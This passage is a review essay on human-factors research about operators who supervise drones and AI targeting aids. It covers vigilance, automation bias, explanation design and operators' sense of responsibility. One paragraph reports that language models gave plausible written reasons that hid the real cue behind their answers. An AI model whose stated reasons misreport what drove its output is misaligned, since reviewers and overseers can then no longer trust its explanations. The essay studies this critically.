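Watching for a misplaced dot is much simpler than supervising drones. In *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wohleber, Matthews and colleagues (2019) tested a task closer to the real job. They trained 131 psychology students for about an hour and then had them supervise four simulated drones for two hours. The drones flew their own routes and sent back images. In the harder of the two main tasks, software put red boxes around the tanks it had identified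 as hostile, and the student had 20 seconds to confirm or overrule its recommendation on whether to strike. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in dimensions and gun length. The software was right 86.7 percent of the time for about half of the students and 60 percent for the rest.

Engagement fell by 1.3 standard deviations over the two hours, but distress did not rise. Wohleber and colleagues had expected distress to rise, and suggest that the light workload prevented it. On a scale from 0 to 100, students with the less reliable software rated their workload at 40 and the others at 32. Worry increased only among those with the less reliable software. The researchers call the result passive fatigue, in which people with too little to do disengage without becoming upset.

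With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tank task held up for about 45 minutes, declined for an hour, and then recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. The students could see from the drones' positions on a map that the task was nearly over. Such a sudden recovery suggests that motivation, as well as exhaustion, affected their accuracy. Operators on an open-ended watch have no known end time to motivate them.

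The students also relied on the software less as they tired. Wohleber and colleagues had predicted the opposite, on the theory that tired people save effort by letting the machine decide. Given the software's accuracy, students in the tank task accepted too many recommendations at first and too few by the end. Perhaps checking the software felt like an extra task, so they stopped checking it and judged the tanks themselves. A target reviewer with poor footage might not be able to judge without the software, so this experiment doesn't show that tired operators won't approve recommendations unchecked.

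Students who reported more distress were less accurate if they had the less reliable software, but somewhat more accurate otherwise. Perhaps a little tension helps when the task is manageable and hurts when it is not. But the students reported their distress after the session, so poor performance may have caused the distress instead.

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), participants supervised a team of simulated vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted for almost half of the time. Some still performed well, and four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time. The second-best performer scored 1 percent below the best, although he was distracted for almost a third of the session. He turned his attention back to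 the screen often enough to help the automation when it required input.

A commander who punished every glance away from the screen might therefore make the job more miserable without making it safer. Drawing a stronger conclusion would be risky, because a mistimed glance does more harm in air defence than in a game. Cummings and colleagues measured attention and performance, so their experiment provides little evidence about whether the participants who coped well felt better than the rest.

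In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012) tested alerts meant to regain operators' attention. Each participant completed two four-hour sessions, one with the alerts and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were often distracted, but may not suit those who could concentrate for long periods.

None of these simulator studies establishes the common rule of thumb that performance falls once people are occupied for more than about 70 percent of the time. *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, an MIT thesis by Hart that seems to draw on the same four-hour experiment, found that busier operators were better at searching for and destroying targets, but their activity hindered the automation's tracking. A single measure of performance would have hidden this trade-off. The share of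 time that someone is busy also doesn't measure how hard the work is. Two reviewers might each be occupied for half a shift, one checking map coordinates and the other deciding whether a figure on a roof is a child.

The 70 percent rule is easy to confuse with a separate finding about reliability. In a comparison of 20 studies, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon concluded that having automation that is right less than about 70 percent of the time is worse than having none. Wohleber and colleagues chose one reliability level above that figure and one below it.

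### Less time for each decision

Most of these experiments gave people too little to do, which is a different problem from having too little time. To isolate the effect of time pressure, researchers could give participants the same machine advice with different limits for judging it, such as 10 seconds, 30 seconds or two minutes. They could then record how often participants accepted good and bad advice, and how stressed they felt.

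Experiments would need to count acceptance of correct recommendations separately from acceptance of wrong ones. Suppose a system's yes-or-no recommendations are right with probability r, and a reviewer overrules a share a of its errors and a share b of its correct answers. Together they are right with probability r(1 − b) + (1 − r)a. The reviewer improves on the system alone only if (1 − r)a is greater than rb, or equivalently if a/b exceeds r/(1 − r). That threshold is 1.5 for software that is right 60 percent of the time and about 6.5 for software that is right 86.7 percent of the time, so a reviewer must be much better at telling errors from correct answers to improve on the more accurate software.

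Time pressure could make a reviewer and the software together less accurate than the software alone. In an invented example, a reviewer with enough time catches 60 percent of the software's errors and wrongly overrules 5 percent of its correct answers, and the pair is right about 90 percent of the time. If haste halves the share of errors she catches and nothing else changes, they are right about 86 percent of the time, slightly less often than the software alone. She would then be responsible for decisions that her involvement had made slightly worse. Accuracy alone is a poor measure, because a team at 86 percent could include a reviewer who approves nearly everything or one who is struggling to check.

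The vigilance experiments provide indirect evidence about pace. When harmless events arrive faster, people detect fewer signals and take longer to detect them, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. They also rate the work as more demanding, according to Warm's chapter. Irregular timing makes the task harder, because people can't rest between events if they don't know when the next one is due. Hemmerich and colleagues note that performance can improve when people set the pace themselves. This fits Karasek's idea that control over one's work offsets its demands, although the finding concerns performance, not strain.

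A fast pace is not necessarily stressful. The card-sorters in Grier and colleagues' experiment had a second and a half per card, paced by a metronome, and were no more distressed than the norm. The inspectors had twice as long for each pattern and ended up distressed. The tasks differed in duration, so they can't be compared directly, but the result suggests that people can tolerate a short burst of quick, easy decisions. It can't be extended to strike approvals, because judging whether to kill someone is not an easy decision.

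Pace also matters when people have to divide their attention. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) ran two experiments in which a total of 123 participants responded to targets on a screen while performing a driving task for about 12 minutes. Performance began to decline at different times on different measures, especially when targets came quickly. Rann and Almor concluded that overload, boredom and weighing trade-offs all played a part. If so, speeding up an operator's queue might harm one part of the job before another, and a supervisor who watched only the first part would misjudge the operator's overall performance.

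Matthews, Wohleber and their coworkers had earlier made their drone simulator much more demanding. According to Wohleber and colleagues' summary of the results, participants tended to be less accurate, leave more images unexamined and use the automation less when overloaded. More distressed participants were also less accurate. The drop in use counts against the expectation that overloaded reviewers will rely on the automation, but the experimenters increased the demands of the whole job, not just the time pressure. In the later study, everyone had the same deadlines of 20 and 30 seconds, so it cannot show what effect a longer deadline would have had.

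The hardest moment may be the change from waiting to hurrying. At the time of Warm's chapter, US Army doctrine expected tank crews to wait near the edge of a battle for up to 72 hours, with little to do, before suddenly entering combat. Warm found very little research on how such a change affects attention. Driving simulators provide some indirect evidence. According to Wohleber and colleagues, automated driving impairs people's alertness after they take back control. Bainbridge worried about this kind of sudden takeover. A missile crew attacked after a quiet night would also have to deal with fear.

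### Students, soldiers and real stakes

Most of the participants in these experiments were students, who had no career at risk and knew that nobody would die if they missed a signal. This could bias the results in either direction, since students may give up sooner or stay calmer when nothing depends on them. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the vigilance decrement is largely an artefact of experiments, which force people to watch displays that no one would choose to watch. Hemmerich and colleagues disagree, citing similar declines in automated driving and military surveillance. But they acknowledge that people who examined mammograms for signs of cancer were one exception, and did not become less sensitive to those signs over time. High stakes may therefore protect performance, but whether they also increase the strain on the person is a separate question.

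Soldiers have taken part in a few studies. In one, described in Warm's chapter, American soldiers stood in a foxhole for three hours of simulated sentry duty and fired a rifle simulator when enemy silhouettes popped up. They detected targets more slowly as time went on, and their predominant mood changed from vigour to fatigue. The researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. The soldiers were motivated and trained for the work, so the decline isn't limited to undergraduates with little interest in the task. However, sentries watch the scene directly, while people who supervise military AI see a machine's interpretation of it.

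Three hours is also short compared with a deployment. In a longer experiment, volunteers worked 12-hour days for three days in a row, alternating four one-hour watches with data entry. They became more drowsy, strained and tired over each day and over the three days as a whole, and reported more physical complaints. Lack of sleep also impairs monitoring. In a simulated radar task, the share of targets that people detected fell from 100 to 70 percent as their time awake increased from 6 to 66 hours. In another study, people who had gone 64 hours without sleep recovered their normal performance after sleeping for eight. Fatigue should lift with sleep in this way, so an operator who still felt exhausted after several nights of proper sleep would have a different problem, which an experiment of a few days could not detect.

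Experimenters have also tended to vary the automation's reliability rather than whether people can follow it. Wohleber and colleagues acknowledge that their software was too simple for studying transparency. Their students never learned why it had drawn a box around a particular tank, but they could look at the gun barrel and decide for themselves. An unreliable system gives people more work if they can check it, but one they cannot check may give them less, because there is nothing to examine, and leave them wondering afterwards whether they approved a mistake.

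## Experiments on whether explanations ease the operator's load

If opacity causes strain, people should feel better when the same software explains its recommendations. Experimenters can test this by giving volunteers one system with several displays, from a bare recommendation to a full account of how the system reached it. They usually measure accuracy, response time, trust and workload, and only occasionally anxiety. For workload, many use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with separate scales for mental, physical and time demands, effort, perceived performance, and frustration, which is the closest of the six to distress.

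These experiments make the AI hard to follow by leaving information off the screen, so they are more relevant to operators whose displays omit available reasons than to operators whose software nobody can interpret.

### Three levels of explanation

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a model that many later experiments use. It defines transparency as an interface's ability to help an operator understand the intent, performance, plans and reasoning of an intelligent agent, meaning software or a robot that acts with some independence. The model adapts the human factors researcher Mica Endsley's theory that people first perceive what is around them, then understand what it means, and then predict what will happen next.

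On a display for one operator who directs several unmanned vehicles, Level 1 would show what the system is doing, including its current goal, the condition of each vehicle and a map of its proposed routes. Level 2 would show why. Larger icons could mark the vehicles that can reach the target soonest, and fainter icons those that suit the task less well. The operator could see that the system passed over the nearest vehicle because that vehicle lacks the right equipment. Level 3 would show the system's predictions and the uncertainty involved. The display might give a completion time and a chance of success, draw wide margins around a route that the vehicle may not follow exactly, and mark an old weather report in red.

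For a target reviewer, level 1 might be "this truck is a missile launcher". Level 2 might add that its outline matches a known type of launcher and that it left a military depot an hour ago. Level 3 might add the software's confidence and the likely damage to the house next door.

Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may not need all three, only the proposed action and the likely outcome. That may be enough for a good decision, but without the reasons, the system would still be opaque to the operator.

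They expected workload to rise with each level because operators would have more to read, although software could offset some of this by doing calculations for them. They did not expect trust to rise in every case, because an operator who sees that a system is unreliable should trust it less. The aim is for people to accept the system's good advice and reject the bad. Lower anxiety is a poor test of whether an explanation has worked, since a reviewer might well become more anxious on learning that a nomination rests on one old phone call.

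### Supervising unmanned vehicles

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked participants to direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first and a second plan. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with transparency. Workload and response time did not, whereas earlier research had found that better performance came with more work and slower responses.

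Participants could catch the agent's errors by comparing its plan with the outside information. A target reviewer who knows that a school has reopened could similarly check the software's reasons against that knowledge.

The flat workload scores do not rule out harm from opacity. Reading an explanation takes effort, but so does trying to understand a recommendation without one. If an explanation takes six seconds to read and saves six seconds of puzzling, response time stays the same, but the operator's experience may be quite different. Researchers would need to score confusion and frustration separately to detect that difference.

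*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five such studies, including Mercado's, for Australia's defence science agency. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, and transparency did not seem to affect response time or self-rated workload. But more information sometimes made performance worse. Only one study measured situation awareness. It found that showing the agent's reasons and predicted outcomes improved awareness, but not when the display also showed the agent's uncertainty.

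Showing uncertainty also had inconsistent effects on how people felt about the system. According to Bhaskara, trust rose in Mercado's experiment only when the display included uncertainty, but *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding it did not raise trust any further. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers and colleagues, 2016) found that uncertainty improved performance but seemed to make the interface less usable. People may make better decisions when they know how unsure a machine is, even if they dislike having that information on the display.

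Extra detail can also discourage people from checking. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles and rerouted it with an agent's help. In the first, participants had information only about their current route. Showing them the agent's reasoning made them less complacent, but adding an ambiguous piece of information made them more complacent again, and their performance fell. In the second, participants also had information about the alternative route, and the agent's reasoning made little difference. Operators who can examine both routes may not need the agent's explanation, which again suggests that opacity matters most when the operator has little other information.

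In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 controlled experiments and concluded that transparency shows promise for improving situation awareness and performance without adding to workload. Their conclusion covers people who respond to a system's proposals or supervise it, but not people who only monitor it. It therefore applies better to someone reviewing proposed targets than to a Patriot crew monitoring its system on a quiet night. The effects also varied with the task and with how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display.

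### Effort, frustration and confusion

A few studies come closer to measuring strain. In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021), 18 students worked in pairs, using tablets to make nine robots move objects across a room. Each pair played four eight-minute games. In one game they received no feedback from the robots. In the others, the feedback appeared over the robots, at the edges of the screen, or in both places.

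The students reported the most effort and frustration when they had no feedback. They reported the least effort with both kinds of feedback, but the least frustration with feedback only at the edges. Mental demand and time pressure did not differ significantly.

This is some of the best evidence that opacity feels bad, but it is weak. The differences in effort and frustration both had p-values of 0.027, and a strict correction for testing six workload scales would require a value below about 0.008. The students without feedback also lacked basic information about what the robots were doing, so their frustration does not show how people respond when a system reports its actions but not its reasons.

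In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) ran a larger experiment with a more military task. They recruited 221 people online and analysed data from 196. Each participant searched 15 simulated buildings on each of three missions, and a robot advised whether to wear light or heavy armour. A search took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy, but participants wearing light armour lost another 20 seconds if they met gunmen. The robot was right 70 percent of the time. The simplest display gave the robot's finding and recommendation. A fuller one added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed, and the fullest also included seven thermal images of the building.

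The robot's advice to wear light armour was of little use without further evidence. Half of the buildings contained gunmen, so when the robot reported that a building was clear, the chance of gunmen was still 30 percent. The expected time lost was 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds with light armour and always seven seconds with heavy armour. A participant who could not look inside should have ignored the robot and worn heavy armour every time. The participants did not know how often the robot was wrong, so most could not have worked this out. The images gave them a way to tell good advice from bad, and in most situations the fullest display was the most likely to move people from high trust to low.

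Akash and colleagues inferred each person's workload from response times. More information usually raised a low workload, but when workload was already high, the danger bar was more likely than the bare recommendation to lower it. The researchers suggest that the bare recommendation confused people, so they took longer to decide. The thermal images were the most likely to keep workload high.

This fits the idea that a moderate explanation is easier to work with than either none or a very full one. But the researchers assumed that slow responses meant high workload and did not ask participants how they felt, and looking through seven images takes time even for someone who is relaxed. Advice to wear light armour also raised the estimated workload more than advice to wear heavy armour, probably because a mistake had worse consequences. If a 20-second penalty in a game can raise estimated workload,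 the stakes of a strike could easily have more effect than the layout of the display.

### Anxiety in automated cars

People in automated cars also depend on a machine whose choices they may not understand, and researchers have asked them how they feel. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) put 64 people in a driving simulator in which the car sometimes braked by itself. Just before it braked, a voice told them what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), or both, or they heard nothing. People who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Drivers preferred to hear only the reason, and those who did drove better. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

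In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) tested whether the timing of an explanation matters. Their 32 participants rode in a simulated automated car that gave no explanation, explained its action beforehand, explained it afterwards, or explained it and then let the person approve or reject it. People trusted and preferred the car more when it explained in advance, but the researchers found no difference in anxiety or mental workload. With so few participants, they could have missed a small difference.

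An operator in the loop has a similar option to approve or reject, so if that option doesn't calm a passenger, it may not calm an operator either. The comparison is limited, because a passenger fears for their own safety and can look through the windscreen to check for an obstacle, while an operator is usually responsible for other people's lives and may have to wait days to learn whether the explanation was right, if they ever do. An explanation after a strike could also be the start of someone's distress, whereas one given after a car has braked settles the matter.

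Performance and comfort can probably move in opposite directions for military operators too. The two-part message made Koo's participants safest, but they found it unpleasant. A military that chose a display by asking operators which one they liked could therefore end up with a worse one.

### The cost of understanding

Studies in the wider literature have produced conflicting results on how explanations affect workload. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) cites some studies in which explanations reduced workload, some in which they increased it and some in which they made little difference. It also proposes a mathematical account of the trade-off between understanding and workload.

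An explanation usually sorts many details into a few groups, much as the word "red" covers many shades. Let X stand for the details, Y for what the person needs to predict, and Z for the explanation. The best explanation maximises

I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

Here I(Y;Z) is the explanation's informativeness, the number of bits of information it carries about what the person needs to predict. I(X;Z) is its complexity, the number of bits it carries about the details. A map divided into two equal regions carries one bit about where something is, and a map divided into eight carries three. β sets how heavily complexity is penalised. The higher β is, the shorter and cruder the favoured explanation. An explanation of a given complexity can only be so informative, so once a designer reaches that limit, the only way to improve understanding is to make the explanation more complex.

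A single explanation would not suit both a reviewer with 20 seconds, who needs a high β, and an investigator who examines the same strike a week later and can use a low one.

Sanneman and colleagues tested the account in two online experiments, with 51 and 47 participants, and excluded a few who failed attention checks or left answers incomplete. In the first experiment, every square of a five-by-five grid had a hidden value. Participants saw a coloured map that grouped the squares into one to eight regions, then had to plan the most valuable path across the grid and rate their workload. The second experiment used the values of colours instead of squares.

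The researchers measured each map's distortion, meaning how badly it predicted the true values. Understanding fell as distortion rose, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.97 on the grids. Workload rose with the map's complexity when the values were random (a correlation of 0.53). When the values changed gradually from square to square, the correlation was 0.23 and not statistically significant. The correlation between complexity and workload was significant across both grids together and in the experiment with colours. Perhaps people can absorb a detailed explanation more easily when it follows a regular pattern.

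Some of the maps were deliberately poor. One set, for example, grouped squares by column, which gave little information about their value. These maps could be as complex as good ones while conveying less. Similarly, an operator could work hard to take in an explanation and understand hardly any more than before.

The experiments are good evidence of a trade-off between understanding and momentary effort, but the participants had no deadline and spent about 20 minutes on the grid survey. The results cannot show whether such effort adds up over months of reviewing targets.

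### A model of explanations that wear people down

Margondai and Mouloua (2026) argue in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* that explanations can themselves cause strain by leading people to question their own judgement, which reduces their sense of control. A target reviewer who sees only an ordinary truck on the video might begin to doubt herself when the software lists 12 factors she had not considered. On their theory, checking her own thinking uses up working memory, and when the load exceeds her capacity she feels less in control and disengages.

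They model the sense of control, A, as a quantity that drifts up or down with random fluctuations:

dA = μ(I)A dt + σA dW

The last term is random, and μ(I) is the drift, which depends on the amount of information I. With the numbers they chose, μ(I) = 0.10 − 0.05I − 0.01I². The drift is positive when I is small and negative above about I = 1.53. At I = 4, which they treat as high transparency, it is −0.26. A person with average working memory disengages when A has fallen by half, which takes about 25 minutes on average.

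All of these figures come from simulations, not from a new experiment on people. Margondai and Mouloua set the values from earlier research and theory, and calibrated the drift to reproduce a pattern in which some explanation helps and too much harms. They also chose a formula for decision quality that rises and then falls as information increases, so the simulations were almost certain to favour a moderate amount of explanation. The simulated people followed the equations by construction, so the close match between the simulations and the formulas is a check on the algebra, not evidence about real people. The algebra is also open to question, because with no explanations the paper's formula for the average sense of control gives about 2.7 after ten units of time, but its table gives 1.27.

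The earlier human studies they cite offer only partial support. By their account, Wanner and colleagues (2021) found that people performed at 55 percent with explanations of how a model works in general, which took a lot of effort, and at 81 to 87 percent with easier explanations of a single output. The kind of explanation may therefore matter more than the amount. They credit the rise-and-fall pattern to Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), but *To Trust or to Think* mainly tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI system's advice, and did not increase the amount of explanation step by step. People in that study gave the worst ratings to the designs that best prevented blind acceptance, which is another case where comfort and performance did not go together.

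The theory is still useful because experiments could prove it wrong. It predicts that people who receive long explanations will report feeling steadily less in control, and that those with less working memory will give up sooner. Margondai and Mouloua have begun an experiment to test most of their predictions.

They also recommend that software give explanations when a person has capacity to spare and withhold them when the person is depleted. Akash and colleagues tried something similar with people, adjusting a robot's display to estimates of each person's trust and workload, and reported that this could improve the joint performance of person and robot. Withholding information from a tired player is harmless in a game, but a tired target reviewer would have to approve strikes with fewer reasons just when she was least able to judge, and would still be responsible for them. Sending her next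 case to a colleague would be safer.

### Comfort without understanding

All of this assumes the explanation is true. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what led the system to its output, and plausible if a person finds it convincing. It can be plausible without being faithful, because explanation tools often produce a simplified account of a complex model after the fact, and people judge that account by whether it makes sense to them.

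Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise missile launchers from photographs in which they nearly always stood on sand. It then labels a water truck in the desert as a launcher because of the sand. An explanation tool highlights the truck because its sharp edges stand out in the image. The reviewer agrees that the truck's outline is suspicious and approves the strike more confidently than she would have without the highlight.

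*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this kind of failure in some tools that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier. The researchers replaced what the classifier had learned with random numbers, which should have changed the highlights completely. Some tools passed this test, but others produced almost the same highlights as before, so those highlights could not have been showing what the classifier had learned.

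Written reasons can mislead in the same way. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave language models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. Those models are now old, but a newer model's fluent reasons would still need checking against what it does.

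An accurate confidence figure can also reassure people more than it should. Confidence of 95 percent looks close to 99 percent, but it means five times as many errors. In a shift of 80 nominations, the expected number of errors would be four at 95 percent and fewer than one at 99 percent. Chen and colleagues recommend that military displays show the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people tend to handle information about losses badly. This might help a planner choose a route. But a reviewer would presumably find it easier to approve a target described as "95 percent likely to be a weapons store" than one described as "one in 20 of these is something else", though the two mean the same.

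An unfaithful explanation could ease an operator's mind during the shift but add to her distress later. If she approved a strike because of an explanation and then learned that it had nothing to do with the software's choice, she might feel deceived as well as guilty. To separate comfort from understanding, an experiment could give one group of operators no explanations, another faithful ones, and a third plausible but unfaithful ones. If both kinds of explanation reduced anxiety equally but only the faithful ones helped operators catch errors, the relief would come from having a reason, whether or not it was the real one.

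## Experiments on lethal decisions made with machine advice

Several research teams have tested how people, mostly soldiers or cadets, respond to machine advice in simulated decisions about killing. Some participants deferred to worthless advice, and others held back because the advice came from a machine. These results only partly support the assumption, common among lawyers and ethicists who write about AI targeting, that reviewers will approve whatever the software recommends.

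### A replica of a targeting system

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested the assumption in *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026). According to the abstract, reprinted in Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting, then ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They planned for participants to assess intelligence about targets in simulated scenarios, and the intelligence would come from either AI or human analysts (University of Haifa, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*).

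Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026) adds in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. His essay and the study's abstract give the direction of the effect but not its size.

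According to the abstract, explanatory features reduced algorithm aversion and led participants to evaluate the system's recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the difference between the groups. The two accounts are compatible, because a difference can become too small to detect without disappearing. Participants became more willing to act on the machine's intelligence once they knew more about it. That is an improvement only if the targets were sound, and it doesn't show that anyone felt better about approving them.

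Aversion in this sense is relative to how people treat human advice. For example, a reviewer who approved 95 of every 100 targets nominated by human analysts and 90 of every 100 nominated by software would show algorithm aversion, yet she would still approve nearly everything the software proposed. The experiments therefore don't contradict reports that reviewers in Gaza approved targets very quickly. People may also be more careful when they know researchers will study their answers.

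Even a sceptical reviewer could authorise far more deaths than her predecessors did. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that decision-support systems threaten restraint in war by multiplying the lawful targets available. In their illustration, human analysts might find 100 targets in a year, while an AI system might find 50 in a day, or 18,250 in a year. If reviewers rejected nine out of ten, they would still approve about 1,800. The argument is theoretical and concerns the law of war, but it also matters for strain, because a reviewer may later regret each death she approved.

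### Cadets identifying aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared future American officers with civilians of about the same age. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point to take a survey in May 2025, and 236 completed it for a tiny amount of course credit. The civilians were 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university. Their responses came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had used to study trust in AI.

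Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, a teammate then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing, and whether its answer was right.

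In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Those seem to be percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

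The civilians had more reason to take advice, since they got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77 percent. The gap persisted after adjustment for practice scores, so skill at the task probably doesn't explain all of it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may help explain it, but they did not test this. The cadets also took the survey three years later than the civilians, after AI tools had become much more familiar.

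The paper's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But the AI was right in only about half of the trials, so the cadets' figure would mean that they rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations.

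The analysis probably counted cadets as rejecting the AI's advice when they were already right and had no reason to switch. The paper describes an analysis limited to trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the analysis contains 516 trials, and 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44 percent of them, would produce only about 519 trials with AI advice of any kind. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that people may keep their first answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine.

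The cadets also showed no significant aversion to AI, switching about as often on its advice as on a human's. The adviser's record mattered more, as they switched nearly twice as often when they had read that the adviser had been extensively tested. This supports giving operators of secret systems a vetted record of test results. Such a record could also spare them some rechecking, though the survey did not ask about effort or stress.

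### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. They ran one experiment with 135 university students and another with 423 American adults online. Participants played the operator of a drone that flew itself to 12 destinations. At each destination they saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

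Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It disagreed at random half of the time, so its advice contained no information.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 percent in the second. They reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 and 66.7 percent of cases, respectively. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from an initial 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent in the first experiment, and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent in the second, which is worse than chance.

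It made no significant difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In the online experiment, a talking humanoid swayed people only slightly more than a machine that displayed its verdict in a text box (67.9 against 65.1 percent). This matters for target reviewers because they are more likely to receive advice as text than from a humanoid.

The confidence ratings are the most relevant results for strain. People who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. People who kept their answer after it disagreed became 8 to 9 points less confident. People who switched to the robot's answer gained little or no confidence. Their ratings went from 49 before the robot spoke to 48 after they switched in the first experiment, and from 50 to 54 in the second.

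A reviewer who overrules a system could thus become less confident even when she was right, while one who defers may remain as uncertain as before. Reviewers are most comfortable when the system's advice matches their own judgment, whether or not that advice has any basis.

Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task doesn't resemble real targeting. It tested memory for a symbol, and participants could not gather more evidence or ask anyone else. They also never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover how bad the robot's advice was, although some real operators don't get this feedback either.

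### How researchers measure agency and responsibility

The theory that responsibility without control causes injury rests on the assumption that operators who follow a machine's advice still regard the result as their own doing. Researchers can test this by asking people how responsible they feel, or by indirectly measuring their sense of agency, the feeling that an action is one's own.

In the indirect method, a person presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay between the two. People tend to perceive the delay as shorter when they acted voluntarily than when they did not. Psychologists call this temporal binding and take a shorter estimate to imply a stronger sense of agency. If the true delay is 500 milliseconds, for example, someone might estimate 430 after pressing the key by choice and 480 after pressing it on command. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities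 in prosocial disobedience*, an experiment on military officer cadets, the real delay was 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the cadets answered on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

Ratings of responsibility and estimates of delay sometimes agree. In *Only giving orders?*, participants pressed keys that determined whether another person received a shock. They rated their responsibility at 89 percent on average when they chose freely and 41 percent when they followed orders. They also estimated longer delays under orders, which implies a weaker sense of agency.

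*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* found that people's feelings of responsibility depended on whether they gave the commands or passed them on, but their estimates of the delay did not differ significantly. It explains that agency concerns the action, while responsibility relates more to its outcome. An operator who clicks "approve" may feel that the click was entirely hers, yet divide responsibility for the death among herself, her commander and the company that wrote the software. People can also adjust a rating of responsibility to match what they think they ought to feel, which is harder to do with an estimate of a delay.

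Time estimates are noisy, and people use the scale differently. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* therefore compared each estimate with the same person's average. The gap in estimates between free and ordered actions differed between junior cadets and civilian students, so results from civilians may not apply to soldiers.

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian and colleagues applied the method to automation. Participants supervised a simulated aircraft and used its autopilot to avoid other traffic, then estimated the delay between their command and the feedback on whether it had worked. Later researchers cite the experiment as evidence that people feel less responsible when a system is more autonomous, although time estimates measure agency, not responsibility.

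### Belgian cadets as drone operators

A group at Belgium's Royal Military Academy used both measures in a military task. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues asked cadets to play drone operators and decide whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. Only some trials posed a moral dilemma. The cadets worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one.

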